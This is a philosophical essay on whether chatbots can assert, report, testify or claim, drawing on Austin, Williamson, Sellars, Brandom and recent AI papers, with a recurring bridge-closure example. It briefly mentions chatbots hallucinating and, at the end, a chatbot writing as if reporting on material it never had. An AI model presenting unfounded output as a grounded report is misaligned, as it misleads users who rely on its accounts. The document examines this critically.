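# Whether Language-Producing Systems Can Assert, Report, Testify or Claim

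## Speech acts, speakers and language models

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, promising or warning. Philosophers developed the theory of speech acts in the middle of the twentieth century, with human speakers in mind. Chatbots now produce the same kinds of sentences, and people say that a chatbot told them the opening hours, reported an error or claimed that a book exists. Philosophers disagree about whether these descriptions are literally true or just convenient shorthand, as when someone says that a thermostat wants the room warmer.

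Most of the dispute so far concerns assertion, roughly the act of presenting something as true. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists authors, the earliest writing in 2010, who hold that chatbots assert. It contrasts their view with Bernard Williams's 1973 remark that our concept of assertion is "tied to the notion of deciding to say something". On this view, a chatbot that never decides anything never asserts anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), by Bayne and a different Williams, finds the considerations on both sides weighty.

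An answer about assertion would not settle whether language models can perform other speech acts. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a machine with all the beliefs that assertion needs might still lack the agency and social standing that an apology needs. Reporting, testifying, relaying and claiming may also differ in what they require of a speaker.

### One sentence, nine producers

It helps to hold the words fixed and vary what produces them. Let the words be "The bridge is closed", and take nine cases.

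- A parrot that lives beside the bridge repeats sounds it has often heard there.
- A recorded announcement plays from a loudspeaker every five minutes. A bridge official recorded it last winter.
- A sensor display lights up the words whenever the barrier trips a switch.
- A toddler sees the lowered barrier, points and says "Bridge closed!"
- A person reading aloud comes to the sentence in a novel.
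- A messenger tells waiting drivers what the bridge keeper told her. She has not seen the bridge.
- An eyewitness watched the barrier come down a minute ago and tells a driver.
- A chatbot answering from its training, with no access to current information, gives the sentence in reply to a driver's question.
- A chatbot reading a live traffic feed gives the same reply after fetching this morning's entry for the bridge.

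The sentence could be true in all nine cases, and a driver could benefit from hearing it in most of them, so neither truth nor usefulness distinguishes assertions from the other cases. Williams and Bayne use similar comparisons. Ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand assert nothing. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is harder to classify, and they think people may well be unsure whether she is asserting anything.

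### Content and force

Content is what a speaker says, and force is the act the speaker performs in saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with three sentences: "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut." All three share the proposition that the door is shut. The speaker asks whether it is true in the first, commands someone to make it true in the second, and asserts it in the third.

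A speaker can also utter a declarative sentence without asserting it. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" does not assert that it is raining. Likewise, "If the bridge is closed, take the ferry" does not assert that the bridge is closed. A person who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" asserts nothing, even if it happens to be raining. The novel-reader in the cast also asserts nothing. Her listeners understand her sentence, but nobody would blame her for misleading them if the real bridge were open.

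A similar contrast appears in chatbot outputs. Williams and Bayne point out that researchers worry when a chatbot "hallucinates", meaning it presents a falsehood as fact, but worry much less about falsehoods in a short story a user requested. The worry makes sense only if some outputs present things as fact and others do not. However, this is evidence about how people classify the outputs, and a sceptic can accept the classification while denying that the outputs have any real illocutionary force.

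The standard vocabulary for speech acts comes from *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the text of lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin distinguished three things a speaker may do at once.

The locutionary act is the act of saying something in the full sense. Austin divided it into making certain noises, uttering them as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar, and using those words with a definite sense and reference. A monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has only made a noise, and the same is presumably true of a parrot. Someone who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means has uttered words but has not used them to mean anything. People who think chatbots understand nothing would class them roughly with this reader.

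The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying the words, such as informing, warning, ordering or asking. A listener may know what the words mean without knowing which act the speaker is performing. If someone shouts "It is going to charge", a listener can fully understand the words and still not know whether the shouter is warning anybody.

The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying the words. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" (locution), thereby urges his hearer to shoot her (illocution), and persuades him to do it (perlocution). The eyewitness at the bridge says that it is closed, warns the driver, and gets him to turn round. A rough test for an illocutionary act is whether the speaker can perform it by naming it. Saying "I warn you that the bridge is closed" gives a warning, but saying "I convince you that the bridge is closed" does not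 by itself convince the driver.

Effects alone are weak evidence that an illocutionary act has occurred. A sensor display can make drivers turn round as effectively as an eyewitness can, perhaps more so. Many people believe what chatbots produce and act on it, but this does not by itself show that chatbots inform or warn anyone.

### Acts that fail and acts that break a rule

Austin also distinguished two ways a speech act can go wrong. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces its name, he has not named the ship, because nobody appointed him to do so. Austin called this kind of failure a misfire. A man who promises to come to dinner with no intention of coming has still made a promise, but in bad faith, which Austin called an abuse.

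A speech act can fail because a performance condition, which must hold for the act to take place, is not met, or because the speaker breaks a norm, which she can do while still performing the act. Philosophers have proposed various norms for assertion, the best known being that one should assert only what one knows. Some theories define assertion by such a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* stresses that, on these theories, an utterance is an assertion because the speaker is subject to the norm, whether or not she obeys it. An eyewitness who saw that the bridge was open but says it is closed has lied, and she could not lie in this way without asserting something.

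This undercuts a common argument about chatbots. Suppose that the chatbot without the traffic feed is wrong about bridges four times in ten, and has no way of knowing about today's closure even when it is right. It is then a poor source. It does not follow that it asserts nothing, because people who speak without knowledge assert things every day. To get to the stronger conclusion one needs an argument that a performance condition is missing, or that the norm does not apply to chatbots in the first place. (Nor does accuracy help the other side much. The sensor display may be right every time.)

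Austin thought that some kinds of ignorance prevent a person from making a statement. If you tell me that there are fifty people in the next room, and you plainly cannot know, I can only take you to be guessing. That seems right when everyone can see that the speaker has no idea, but less right when the speaker hides it and wants to be believed. Austin also held that a supposed statement about something that does not exist is void, as a sale is void if the goods have already burnt. His view implies that a chatbot that produces a sentence about a bridge nobody ever built has not made even a false statement.

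It is also an open question whether a speech act depends on its hearer. Austin required "uptake", meaning that somebody hears the utterance and understands what act it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion gives a case against requiring uptake for every speech act. Bill says that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has failed to tell Lisa, but he has still asserted that the station is closed. So uptake appears to be necessary for telling someone something but not for asserting it.

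### Five acts

To assert is to present a proposition as true. Assertion is the least demanding of the five acts, though theories differ greatly over what it requires.

To report is to say how things are based on one's own observation, record or action. An eyewitness can report that a bridge is closed, but a messenger who heard this from the bridge keeper can report only what he told her.

To testify is to tell someone that something is so in a way that invites them to take the speaker's word for it, whether in a courtroom or elsewhere. The eyewitness testifies when she tells a driver, "The bridge is closed, I'd turn back". To relay is to pass on what another source said as that source's word, not the speaker's own. The messenger relays if she says "The keeper says it's closed". If she says only "It's closed", the drivers may reasonably think she is vouching for it herself.

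To claim something is to put a proposition forward in one's own name and undertake to defend or withdraw it if challenged. A speaker can withdraw a claim because speech acts create commitments that outlast the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts, an assertion, unlike a punch, can be taken back days later.

Many authors would not separate claiming from asserting. Williams and Bayne give "stating", "affirming" and "claiming" as near synonyms of "asserting", and the encyclopedia entry on assertion defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. Austin saw no essential difference among "I state", "I maintain", "I inform you" and "I testify", although he allowed that someone might yet establish one. The narrower sense of "claim" therefore needs its own defence. It is attractive because it isolates the undertaking to answer challenges, which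 a toddler or a chatbot might lack even if it can present something as true.

### How a chatbot comes to produce the sentence

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of numerical weights, that computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", the network might give "be" the highest probability. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

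In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting text and code, often trillions of words of it. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes the traditional way to get a rudimentary assistant from a base model. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has the network write the Assistant's next turn. One early version of this input began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful.

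Post-training then changes the weights again. Developers first train the network on chosen examples of good responses, then on judgements of its own responses. People supply some of these judgements by ranking responses, and the rest come from automated graders, which may be networks trained to predict human rankings.

Instructions and tools shape a model's output without changing its weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares them to software, which changes what a processor does but not its circuits. The company usually places some standing instructions before anything the user types. A tool typically works through text too. The network produces a request for the traffic feed, an ordinary program fetches the entry and adds it to the input, and the network continues from there. The two chatbots at the bridge could therefore have identical weights, even though one has this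 morning's entry in its input and the other has only what it retained from pretraining, perhaps traces of news stories about a closure two years ago.

Post-training optimises a chatbot's network for things other than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that a chatbot only predicts tokens and so cannot do anything as sophisticated as assert. Millière and Buckner call this sort of inference the redescription fallacy. Their argument does not show that chatbots assert, but it means that one has to examine the trained network, because the way it was trained leaves the question open.

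### Candidates for the speaker

Suppose the chatbot with the traffic feed is right and the driver asks who told him. The answer is obvious for the eyewitness, but for the chatbot there are at least five candidates: the network, the single conversation, the character the network presents, the product and the company.

The network is a natural but awkward first choice for the speaker. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys the options and sets out the philosopher David Chalmers's objections to this one. The network itself is an abstract function. It does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. While it tells one driver that the bridge is closed, it may be writing a story for someone else in which the bridge is open. Choosing the hardware instead does not help, because successive steps of one conversation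 may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may serve many conversations at once.

This gives several authors a reason to identify the speaker with a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Such a thread can survive a change of network partway through, as when a product switches to a slower model for a hard question. Beckmann and Butlin think the case for the single conversation is stronger if a change of network counts as the start of a new individual.

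Jonathan Birch, whose view Beckmann and Butlin also discuss, argues that there is no lasting interlocutor, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of the conversation to the next, and these links are too weak to create one. His argument has some merit. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) describes a widely used kind of programming interface in which nothing carries over between calls, so the program has to send the entire message history each time. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network draws on much more than the words in the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels of information from earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Resending the history does not obviously defeat this reply,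 because the same network can recompute the same internal information from the same text, though it does make the continuity look rather unlike a person's memory.

Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story", from the network that generates the story and from the whole deployed system. An exchange in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows why this distinction might be useful. Llama 3.3 70B, while playing a role, answered that it was a large language model but also an engineer. After the researchers altered its internal activity to steer it away from its default Assistant character, it answered that it was not a language model. The second answer is false if "I" refers to the network, but if "I" refers to an imaginary engineer, it is what that engineer would say.

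Keeling and Street, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), go further and argue that the character plausibly has a mind while the network underneath has none. They rely on the view that to have a mind is to show patterns of behaviour that others can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires. One difficulty with treating the character as the speaker is that characters in ordinary fiction assert things only within the fiction, whereas the driver wants to know about a real bridge.

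The remaining candidates are the product (the network together with its instructions, tools and stored data, under a single name) and the company that runs it. Only the company is uncontroversially able to issue a correction or pay for a mistake, but it's possible that nobody who works there saw the sentence before the driver did.

There may be no single right choice of speaker. Shanahan, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), lists several possible referents of a chatbot's "I", including the network, the instance serving one user, and the network plus the suspended state of one ongoing conversation. Beckmann and Butlin accept that different questions may call for different answers, and the five acts give some reason to agree. The morning's traffic entry went into one conversation and did not change the network's weights, so if anything has a record to report from, it is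 the conversation or the product. Only something that still exists when a claim is challenged can withdraw it, and by then the driver may have deleted the conversation and the company may have replaced the network.

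## What asserting requires

To assert something is to present it as true, but that phrase is hard to turn into a test, because someone who guesses that the bridge is closed also presents this as true in a sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion says the phrase explains little until someone defines "presenting" without relying on the notion of assertion. Philosophers have offered at least five accounts that are more precise. In each, p stands for any proposition, such as that the bridge is closed.

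- On the belief account, a speaker asserts that p if she says that p and intends her hearer to take this as a reason to think she believes it.
- On the norm account, she asserts that p if, in saying that p, she comes under a rule that she must say it only if she knows it (or meets some other standard).
- On the common ground account, she asserts that p if she says that p and thereby proposes that everyone in the conversation take p for granted from then on.
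- On the commitment account, she asserts that p if she says that p, presents it as true, and thereby becomes open to criticism if p is false and responsible for backing it up if challenged.
- On the function account, an utterance asserts that p if it means that p and its function is to inform people that p.

An earlier, simpler version of the belief account held that the speaker's belief causes her to speak. That cannot be right for liars, who lack the belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish avoided the problem in 1979 by appealing to what the speaker intends the hearer to think, and they also required her to express an intention that the hearer believe p. Their account requires every asserter to have fairly sophisticated thoughts about other people's thoughts. In 2002 Bernard Williams proposed a less demanding version, on which a sincere assertion is just a direct expression of belief and only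 insincere speakers need an intention about the hearer.

The common ground account comes from Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation. Stalnaker represents what the participants take for granted as the set of possible worlds in which every shared proposition is true. If the drivers accept that the bridge is closed, the worlds in which it is open are removed from the set. If they had already accepted it, no worlds are removed and the remark was pointless. Stalnaker did not offer the model as a definition of assertion, and it would be too broad as one, because "Suppose the bridge is closed" removes the same worlds. Participants need only accept a proposition for the purposes of the conversation.

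Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), works out the commitment account in most detail. He argues that an asserter can be blamed if what she says is false and must also answer challenges to it. Earlier authors treated these two responsibilities as one, but a speaker can have either without the other. A man at a work dinner says "I bet they're in bed together" about two absent colleagues, although he knows that one of them is at the office finishing paperwork. His colleagues can blame him for the falsehood, but if they ask how he knows, he can answer that he was only guessing. A debater who has agreed to defend eating children must answer challenges, but nobody may blame her for saying something false. Marsili also requires the speaker to present p as true, because of an example from Peter Pagin. Someone who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed"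 takes on both responsibilities but doesn't quite say that Socrates never existed. For Marsili, presenting p as true means doing something that counts as incorrect if p is false.

Pagin's own account is close to the function account. He takes an assertion to be an utterance that is "prima facie informative". By default, the speaker says it partly because it is true, and the hearer's confidence in it rises to above one half.

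### The knowledge rule

The norm account has attracted the most discussion, mainly because of a rule that Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996: one must assert p only if one knows p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports that he compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without authority. Three observations are supposed to support the rule.

One argument that asserting requires knowledge concerns lotteries. Suppose the organisers have drawn the winning ticket but not announced it, and I tell you "Your ticket did not win" purely because of the odds. This seems wrong however many tickets there are. If high probability were enough, a large enough lottery would make the remark acceptable. Williamson's explanation is that I don't know that your ticket lost.

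People also ask "How do you know?" of anyone who asserts something, even if she said nothing about knowing. She cannot avoid the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If she answers "Well, I think so", she has retreated to something weaker.

The last observation is that "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. The rule explains why. I may assert the whole sentence only if I know it, and knowing a conjunction requires knowing both halves. So I must know that it's raining and also know that I don't know it's raining. Nobody can know something false, so the second half implies that I don't know it's raining, which contradicts the first. No one could ever properly assert the sentence.

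The challenge "How do you know?" is the weakest support for a rule requiring knowledge. "Are you sure?" is just as natural a response, so the same reasoning would establish a rule requiring certainty. A speaker can also usually satisfy the challenger by giving good reasons, without proving that she knows. The other two observations may be explainable without such a rule. If asserters represent themselves as knowing what they say, the lottery remark is bad because it misleads, and misleading people is wrong in general.

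Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that a speaker needs only to believe what she asserts, and that belief itself takes little evidence. If Miriam is counting on one lottery ticket out of 2,000 for her retirement, nobody would object to her friend saying "You're not going to win the lottery!" Similarly, if 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala, "Ninety-eight" is a perfectly good answer to the question of how many guests there will be. Yet if each guest has an independent one per cent chance of not turning up, the probability that all 98 come is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37 per cent.

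One could object that these are predictions or guesses, not assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst ask for a way to tell the difference that doesn't already assume a strong rule. Marsili's test of challenges may provide one in some cases. In another of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, a game-show contestant admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, the host tells her to guess, and she says "The war started in 1760." It would be silly to ask her how she knows, which suggests that she was guessing. The gala answer is harder to dismiss as a guess, because listeners would expect the speaker to explain where the number came from.

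Defenders of a belief rule also need to explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. Mandelkern and Dorst deny that strong rules explain the full range of such sentences, and hold that whatever explains them is compatible with their view. Bach suggests that belief is the only requirement specific to assertion, but that people ought to believe only what they know. Someone who says the sentence therefore expresses a belief while admitting that she ought not to have it.

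Experiments have not settled the matter, though they now lean against both rules. In a 2013 study, John Turri described Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most participants said no, which supported rules that require truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel then pointed out that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong. When they removed this detail and asked what she was permitted to say, most participants allowed the false statement. Markus Kneer found that people accept assertions made on good evidence, whether or not the speaker knows, but not those based on a hunch. This suggests that assertion requires more than belief but less than knowledge. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced Turri's results to the word "should", which participants interpreted as being about what would serve Maria's aims.

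### When a rule is in force

A speaker who breaks the rule still asserts, so the main question for chatbots is whether any such rule applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, a supplement to the entry on assertion, considers three ways a rule could come to apply to speakers and finds a problem with each. The community might accept the rule, but that acceptance would have to be tacit, given how much philosophers disagree about what the rule is. The rule might belong to the nature of assertion, whatever anyone thinks, but then it is unclear how it could influence what people do. Or each speaker might have her own rule, but then people with different rules should constantly misread one another, and they don't seem to.

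In *Constitutive Rules*, Reiland defends a more demanding answer, that speakers assert only if they grasp the rule of assertion and accept it. A tourist who turns right on a red light in New York breaks a traffic rule even if he has never heard of it, but two people pushing carved pieces around a board are playing chess only if they grasp the rules and accept them for the occasion. For Reiland, someone can accept a rule and still break it. A basketball player who fouls deliberately and takes the penalty is still playing, while a batter who refuses to leave after his third strike has stopped playing baseball. A liar still asserts because she publicly commits herself to the rule she breaks, much as someone can promise to repay a loan while intending to keep the money.

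On one version of this view, competent speakers accept the rule of assertion by default and need to do something only to opt out, such as making it clear that they are testing a microphone.

I doubt that a speaker can come under the rule as the tourist does, with no grasp of it. Traffic law can apply to the tourist's right turn because right turns exist independently of the law, but a rule about assertions applies only to assertions, and one has to identify those first. If the rule covers every declarative sentence whose producer hasn't opted out, it also covers the recorded announcement and the sensor display. Understanding the rule isn't enough either, since a spectator can understand chess without playing. That leaves acceptance, which is also the hardest of the three to establish for a machine.

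### Four people who say the words

The accounts can be checked against the cases of a liar, an actor, a person testing a microphone and a person reading a novel aloud. Nearly everyone agrees that the liar asserts and the other three don't.

Some lies are a problem for the belief account. An ordinary liar satisfies it, because she wants her hearer to think she believes what she says. But a suspect may keep denying everything to detectives who he knows have him on film. He has no hope of making them think he believes his denial, yet he is still asserting it, and still lying. His denial easily counts as an assertion on the commitment and norm accounts, since he is open to blame and breaks the rule. On the common ground account, he makes a proposal that he expects the detectives to reject. A defender of the function account has to say that informing people is the function of this kind of utterance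 in general, and that liars exploit that function.

An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage represents himself, in one sense, as believing it, but he doesn't assert it. This is a problem for a looser belief account, on which to assert something is to represent oneself as believing it. The version based on intentions avoids the problem, because he doesn't intend the audience to think that he, the actor, believes the line. The common ground account needs a distinction between the real conversation and the play, because the audience takes the line for granted in following the plot. An account can't rely on a special word or tone that marks assertion either, because, as Donald Davidson observed, actors would use the same mark.

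The microphone tester and the novel-reader are easy cases as long as everyone can see what they are doing. A harder case is a technician at the bridge who tests a loudspeaker with the words "The bridge is closed", causing a driver who cannot see her to turn round. She intended nothing by the words, so on the belief account she asserted nothing. On the default version of the norm account, she seems to have asserted by accident, because she never made it clear that she was opting out. Marsili notes that philosophers disagree about whether unintentional assertion is possible, and leaves room for an optional clause requiring the speaker to commit herself knowingly and intentionally. This clause matters a great deal for chatbots, because if they have no intentions, they can assert only if unintentional assertion is possible.

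### What a chatbot would need

With suitable revisions, all five accounts give the same verdicts on people in ordinary circumstances. They give different verdicts on chatbots because they differ in what mental states they require a speaker to have.

| Account | Understanding | Attitudes | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The sentence, and how a hearer will take it | Beliefs, and an intention about the hearer's thoughts | A concept of its own beliefs, except for sincere speech on Bernard Williams's version |
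| Norm | The sentence, and at least an implicit grasp of the rule | Acceptance of the rule | None in order to assert; some sense of what it knows in order to follow the rule |
| Common ground | The sentence, and what the user already takes for granted | An intention to change what is taken for granted | A record of what it has accepted so far |
| Commitment | The sentence, and what counts as a challenge or an answer | None, unless it must commit itself intentionally | Enough memory of its statements to defend or withdraw them |
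| Function | None, as long as its outputs depend on the facts | None | None |

A speaker can assert something without knowing whether she believes it or knows it. To intend that a driver think I believe the bridge is closed, I need the idea of my believing something, but I don't need to know whether I do believe it. A speaker needs some sense of the limits of her knowledge only to obey the knowledge rule by more than luck. The chatbot without the traffic feed would especially need that sense to do so.

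The function account is the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy, but it is too permissive. The sensor display at the bridge has the function of informing drivers, and its output depends on the barrier, yet few people would say that it asserts anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn therefore treat a descriptive function as only one of two requirements. The other is that those who deal with the speaker can impose sanctions on it. They argue that a base model fails even the first requirement, since its outputs function only to be probable continuations.

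### The case that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. One is that many chatbot outputs have an informative function. Developers may give a network this function when they fine-tune it for accuracy, and people keep using chatbots for many purposes only because the outputs are informative often enough. Being informative therefore helps explain why chatbots still exist, much as pumping blood helps explain why hearts exist.

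Another reason is that chatbots switch between modes. A hallucination differs from a requested short story, for example, and chatbots also appear to ask questions, recommend, warn, pretend and quote, none of which the sensor display can do. On Reiland's view these switches matter a good deal, because a speaker who marks some of her sentences as fiction opts out of the rule of assertion for them, and opting out makes sense only if the rule applies to her other sentences. But a chatbot might reproduce the signs of opting out without accepting any rule.

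Their remaining reason is behavioural. People expect an asserter to defend what she said, give her reasons, avoid contradicting herself a moment later, and take the statement back if it proves unsupported. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. They conclude only that the case for counting chatbots as asserters is much stronger than the case for thermometers, clocks and recorded messages, not that chatbots must be asserters.

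Defending and retracting are things a speaker does, whereas commitment is a matter of what others may hold her to. A suspect who stonewalls never retracts anything but is still fully committed to what he has said. A chatbot could withdraw every false statement on request and still not be answerable for any of them. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions always create commitments to particular people, so if a chatbot's sentence counts as an assertion but nobody has taken on the commitment, no one is responsible for it.

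Williams and Bayne place the output of language-producing systems in an intermediate category, proto-assertion, which falls short of full assertion. They consider the objections from understanding, attitudes, awareness of other minds, and norms serious, even if none shows that the relevant capacity is wholly absent.

### Several conceptions at once

Each of the three reasons bears most directly on a different account: informative function on the function account, switching modes on the norm account, and defending and retracting on the commitment account. This helps explain why people who start from different accounts disagree about chatbots. Marsili makes this the basis of a pluralist proposal in *Rethinking Illocutionary Force in the Age of AI* (2025) and *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*. He extends several conceptions of assertion to machines rather than defending one. He argues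 that machine utterances satisfy these conceptions to different degrees, which is why language models seem to assert in one sense and not in another.

The proposal resolves some disagreements. If one person means that a chatbot's outputs have the function of informing, and another means that nobody can hold the chatbot to them, both may be right. The proposal is more plausible because the accounts nearly always agree about people. Ordinary speakers therefore never had to choose among them, and there may be no fact about which one the word "assert" picks out. Herman Cappelen goes further and holds that "assertion" does not pick out any kind of act that people engage in.

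Pluralism does not resolve every disagreement, since two philosophers who both accept the belief account can still dispute whether chatbots have beliefs. It is also in some tension with Marsili's own definition, which states necessary and sufficient conditions for asserting. If that definition is correct, a chatbot that undertakes no commitment does not assert, even if it satisfies the other accounts. He can reply that the definition captures how we apply the word to people, and that we need a looser one for machines. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever similarly predicted in 2021 that a less human-centred notion of assertion would fit machines. Williams and Bayne object that someone would have to develop this notion and show that it is better than the existing ones by some agreed standard.

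The choice of conception also has practical consequences. A driver who takes a twenty-mile detour because a chatbot wrongly told him that the bridge was closed wants to know whether anyone has to answer for the mistake, and only the commitment account is useful for that. He may not care whether the chatbot's output had an informative function.

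## What reporting requires

Someone who merely guesses that the bridge is closed can assert that it is, but she cannot report it, because a report has to rest on something the speaker has observed, recorded or done. This ground is a performance condition, so a speaker who lacks it has made no report at all, however sincere she sounds. Truth is not a performance condition, so an eyewitness who mistakes the boom of a maintenance truck for the barrier and tells drivers that the bridge is closed has still made a report, though a false one. If a man who slept until two tells the police that a white van hit the railing at noon, he has reported nothing, even if a white van did hit it. His statement would then be true but spurious, and the police would discard it once they learned he had been asleep, without investigating the van further.

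To report something, a speaker must have observed it, and the observation must explain why she says what she says. Suppose a ferry company pays a woman to tell drivers that the bridge is closed, whether or not it is, and one morning she sees the barrier come down. She would have told drivers the same thing if the barrier had stayed up, so what she saw doesn't explain why she says it.

The sensor display passes this test, since it would have stayed dark if the barrier had stayed up. If the display still does not report anything, reporting must require more than a causal link to the fact.

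### Sellars on observation reports

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the most influential account of what else reporting requires. He argued against the idea that knowledge rests on observations people could make without knowing anything else. His example is someone who looks at a thing and says "This is green." Sellars thought her words express observational knowledge only if she meets three conditions.

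- She responds reliably: in good light, she tends to say "This is green" when she is looking at something green, and not otherwise.
- She has mastered the concepts she uses.
- She knows that her own utterances of "This is green" are reliable signs that something green is there.

According to Sellars, a person who has the concept of green must have learned which conditions are right for telling a colour by looking. He imagines John, who works in a necktie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John calls a tie green, but when a friend takes it out into the street, it turns out to be blue.

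The demand that a reporter know her own reliability comes from Sellars's explanation of why reports carry authority. If Jones says the tie is green, and he is reliable about colours in this light, a hearer can infer that the tie is green. Sellars held that Jones must recognise this authority too, so he must be able to draw the same inference from his own words.

Strictly speaking, Sellars's theory is about when a report expresses knowledge, and people can report things they don't know. The toddler who points at the barrier and says "Bridge closed!" responds to what she sees and has some grasp of the words, but she has no opinion about whether her utterances are reliable signs of anything. It still seems natural to say that she reported the closure, and someone who accepts everything Sellars says about knowledge could agree.

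### The regress objection

Sellars's demand that observers know they are reliable seems to imply that no child could ever make a first observation. To know that my saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things, I need evidence, presumably earlier occasions when I said it and something green was there. But to have known then that something green was there, I must already have known that I was reliable, which would take still earlier occasions, and so on.

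Sellars replied that Jones must know now that he said "green" around green things in the past, but need not have known it at the time. As a child he said it out of trained habit, and his words expressed no knowledge. Once he has the concepts, he can remember those episodes and cite them as evidence that he is reliable. In a footnote added in 1963, Sellars explained that a person can directly remember a past fact that he had no concepts for when it was present.

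This blocks the regress, but it is a strained description of how people know they can tell colours. Few adults remember learning colour words, let alone enough instances to support a generalisation. Jones more plausibly relies on the fact that other people rarely correct him. He would have to hear and understand them, which takes further observation. Sellars can accept this, because he thought a child acquires many pieces of observational knowledge together, along with a good deal of other knowledge, after a long period of merely making the right noises.

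### Brandom's parrot and thermometer

Robert Brandom keeps the first two conditions but relaxes the demand for self-knowledge. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he reads Sellars as holding that an observation report has two layers: a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things, and the ability to use that response in reasoning.

A parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things has only a disposition to respond to them, as a thermometer has to temperature. Unlike a human reporter, the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as implying that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green all over. For Brandom, this difference in what they can do with the words makes the human a reporter, and greater accuracy would bring the parrot no closer to being one.

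Brandom allows someone else to be the one who recognises that the reporter is reliable. In one of his examples, an archaeologist has learned to tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds just by looking. She can't point to any feature that guides her, and she distrusts her hunches so much that she always checks them under a microscope before publishing. Her colleagues have noticed that the hunches are nearly always right. When she looks at a sherd and finds herself thinking it is Toltec, they can reasonably credit her with knowing that it is, though she would not credit herself.

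A person can know that she is able to do something without knowing how she does it. Philosophers often cite hatchery workers who sort male chicks from female ones at a glance but cannot say what they are looking for. A worker who has seen her own success rate passes Sellars's test, because it does not require her to explain her method. The archaeologist fails that test because she doubts that she is reliable at all, but she passes Brandom's as long as her colleagues have been keeping track of her results.

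Brandom's verdict seems better for reporting. If she mutters "Toltec" and a colleague writes it down, he has learned something from her observation, and her low opinion of her own eye doesn't change where the information came from. The verdict also fits the toddler, and it allows that machines could report, because a developer may have measured a system's reliability even if the system has no information about it.

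However, the archaeologist does know that there is a sherd in front of her, which neither account makes much of. If she could not tell looking at a sherd from imagining one, and said "Toltec" in the same way in both cases, she might still identify real sherds as well as ever, but her colleagues would have to check each time whether she had one in her hand before they could use what she said. A speaker can be useful without knowing how reliable she is, as long as she can tell whether she is observing anything. Several of the systems below have trouble telling this.

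### Answering from training alone

The chatbot without the traffic feed cannot report that the bridge is closed today, because the closure has no effect on its output. Anything its weights encode about the bridge comes from text that people wrote before training ended. Older facts, such as the year the bridge opened, do affect its output, but only through other people's writing, so at best the chatbot is passing on what they said.

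A language model may well do better on concepts than Brandom's parrot, which only says "red". The model can also say that red things are coloured, and that nothing is red and green in the same place. The blogger rodney, in *The Space of Reasons*, becomes less confident about denying concepts to a system as the system makes more of these connections. Whether the connections amount to understanding is a question about meaning, but even if they do, they don't supply an observation, and the model would still lack the parrot's ability to respond to red things.

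A language-producing system could in principle detect that it has no ground for a report, since the traffic entry or essay it would report on is either in its input or not. In practice, a chatbot may still write as if it were reporting, as the writer Amanda Guinzburg found in 2025.

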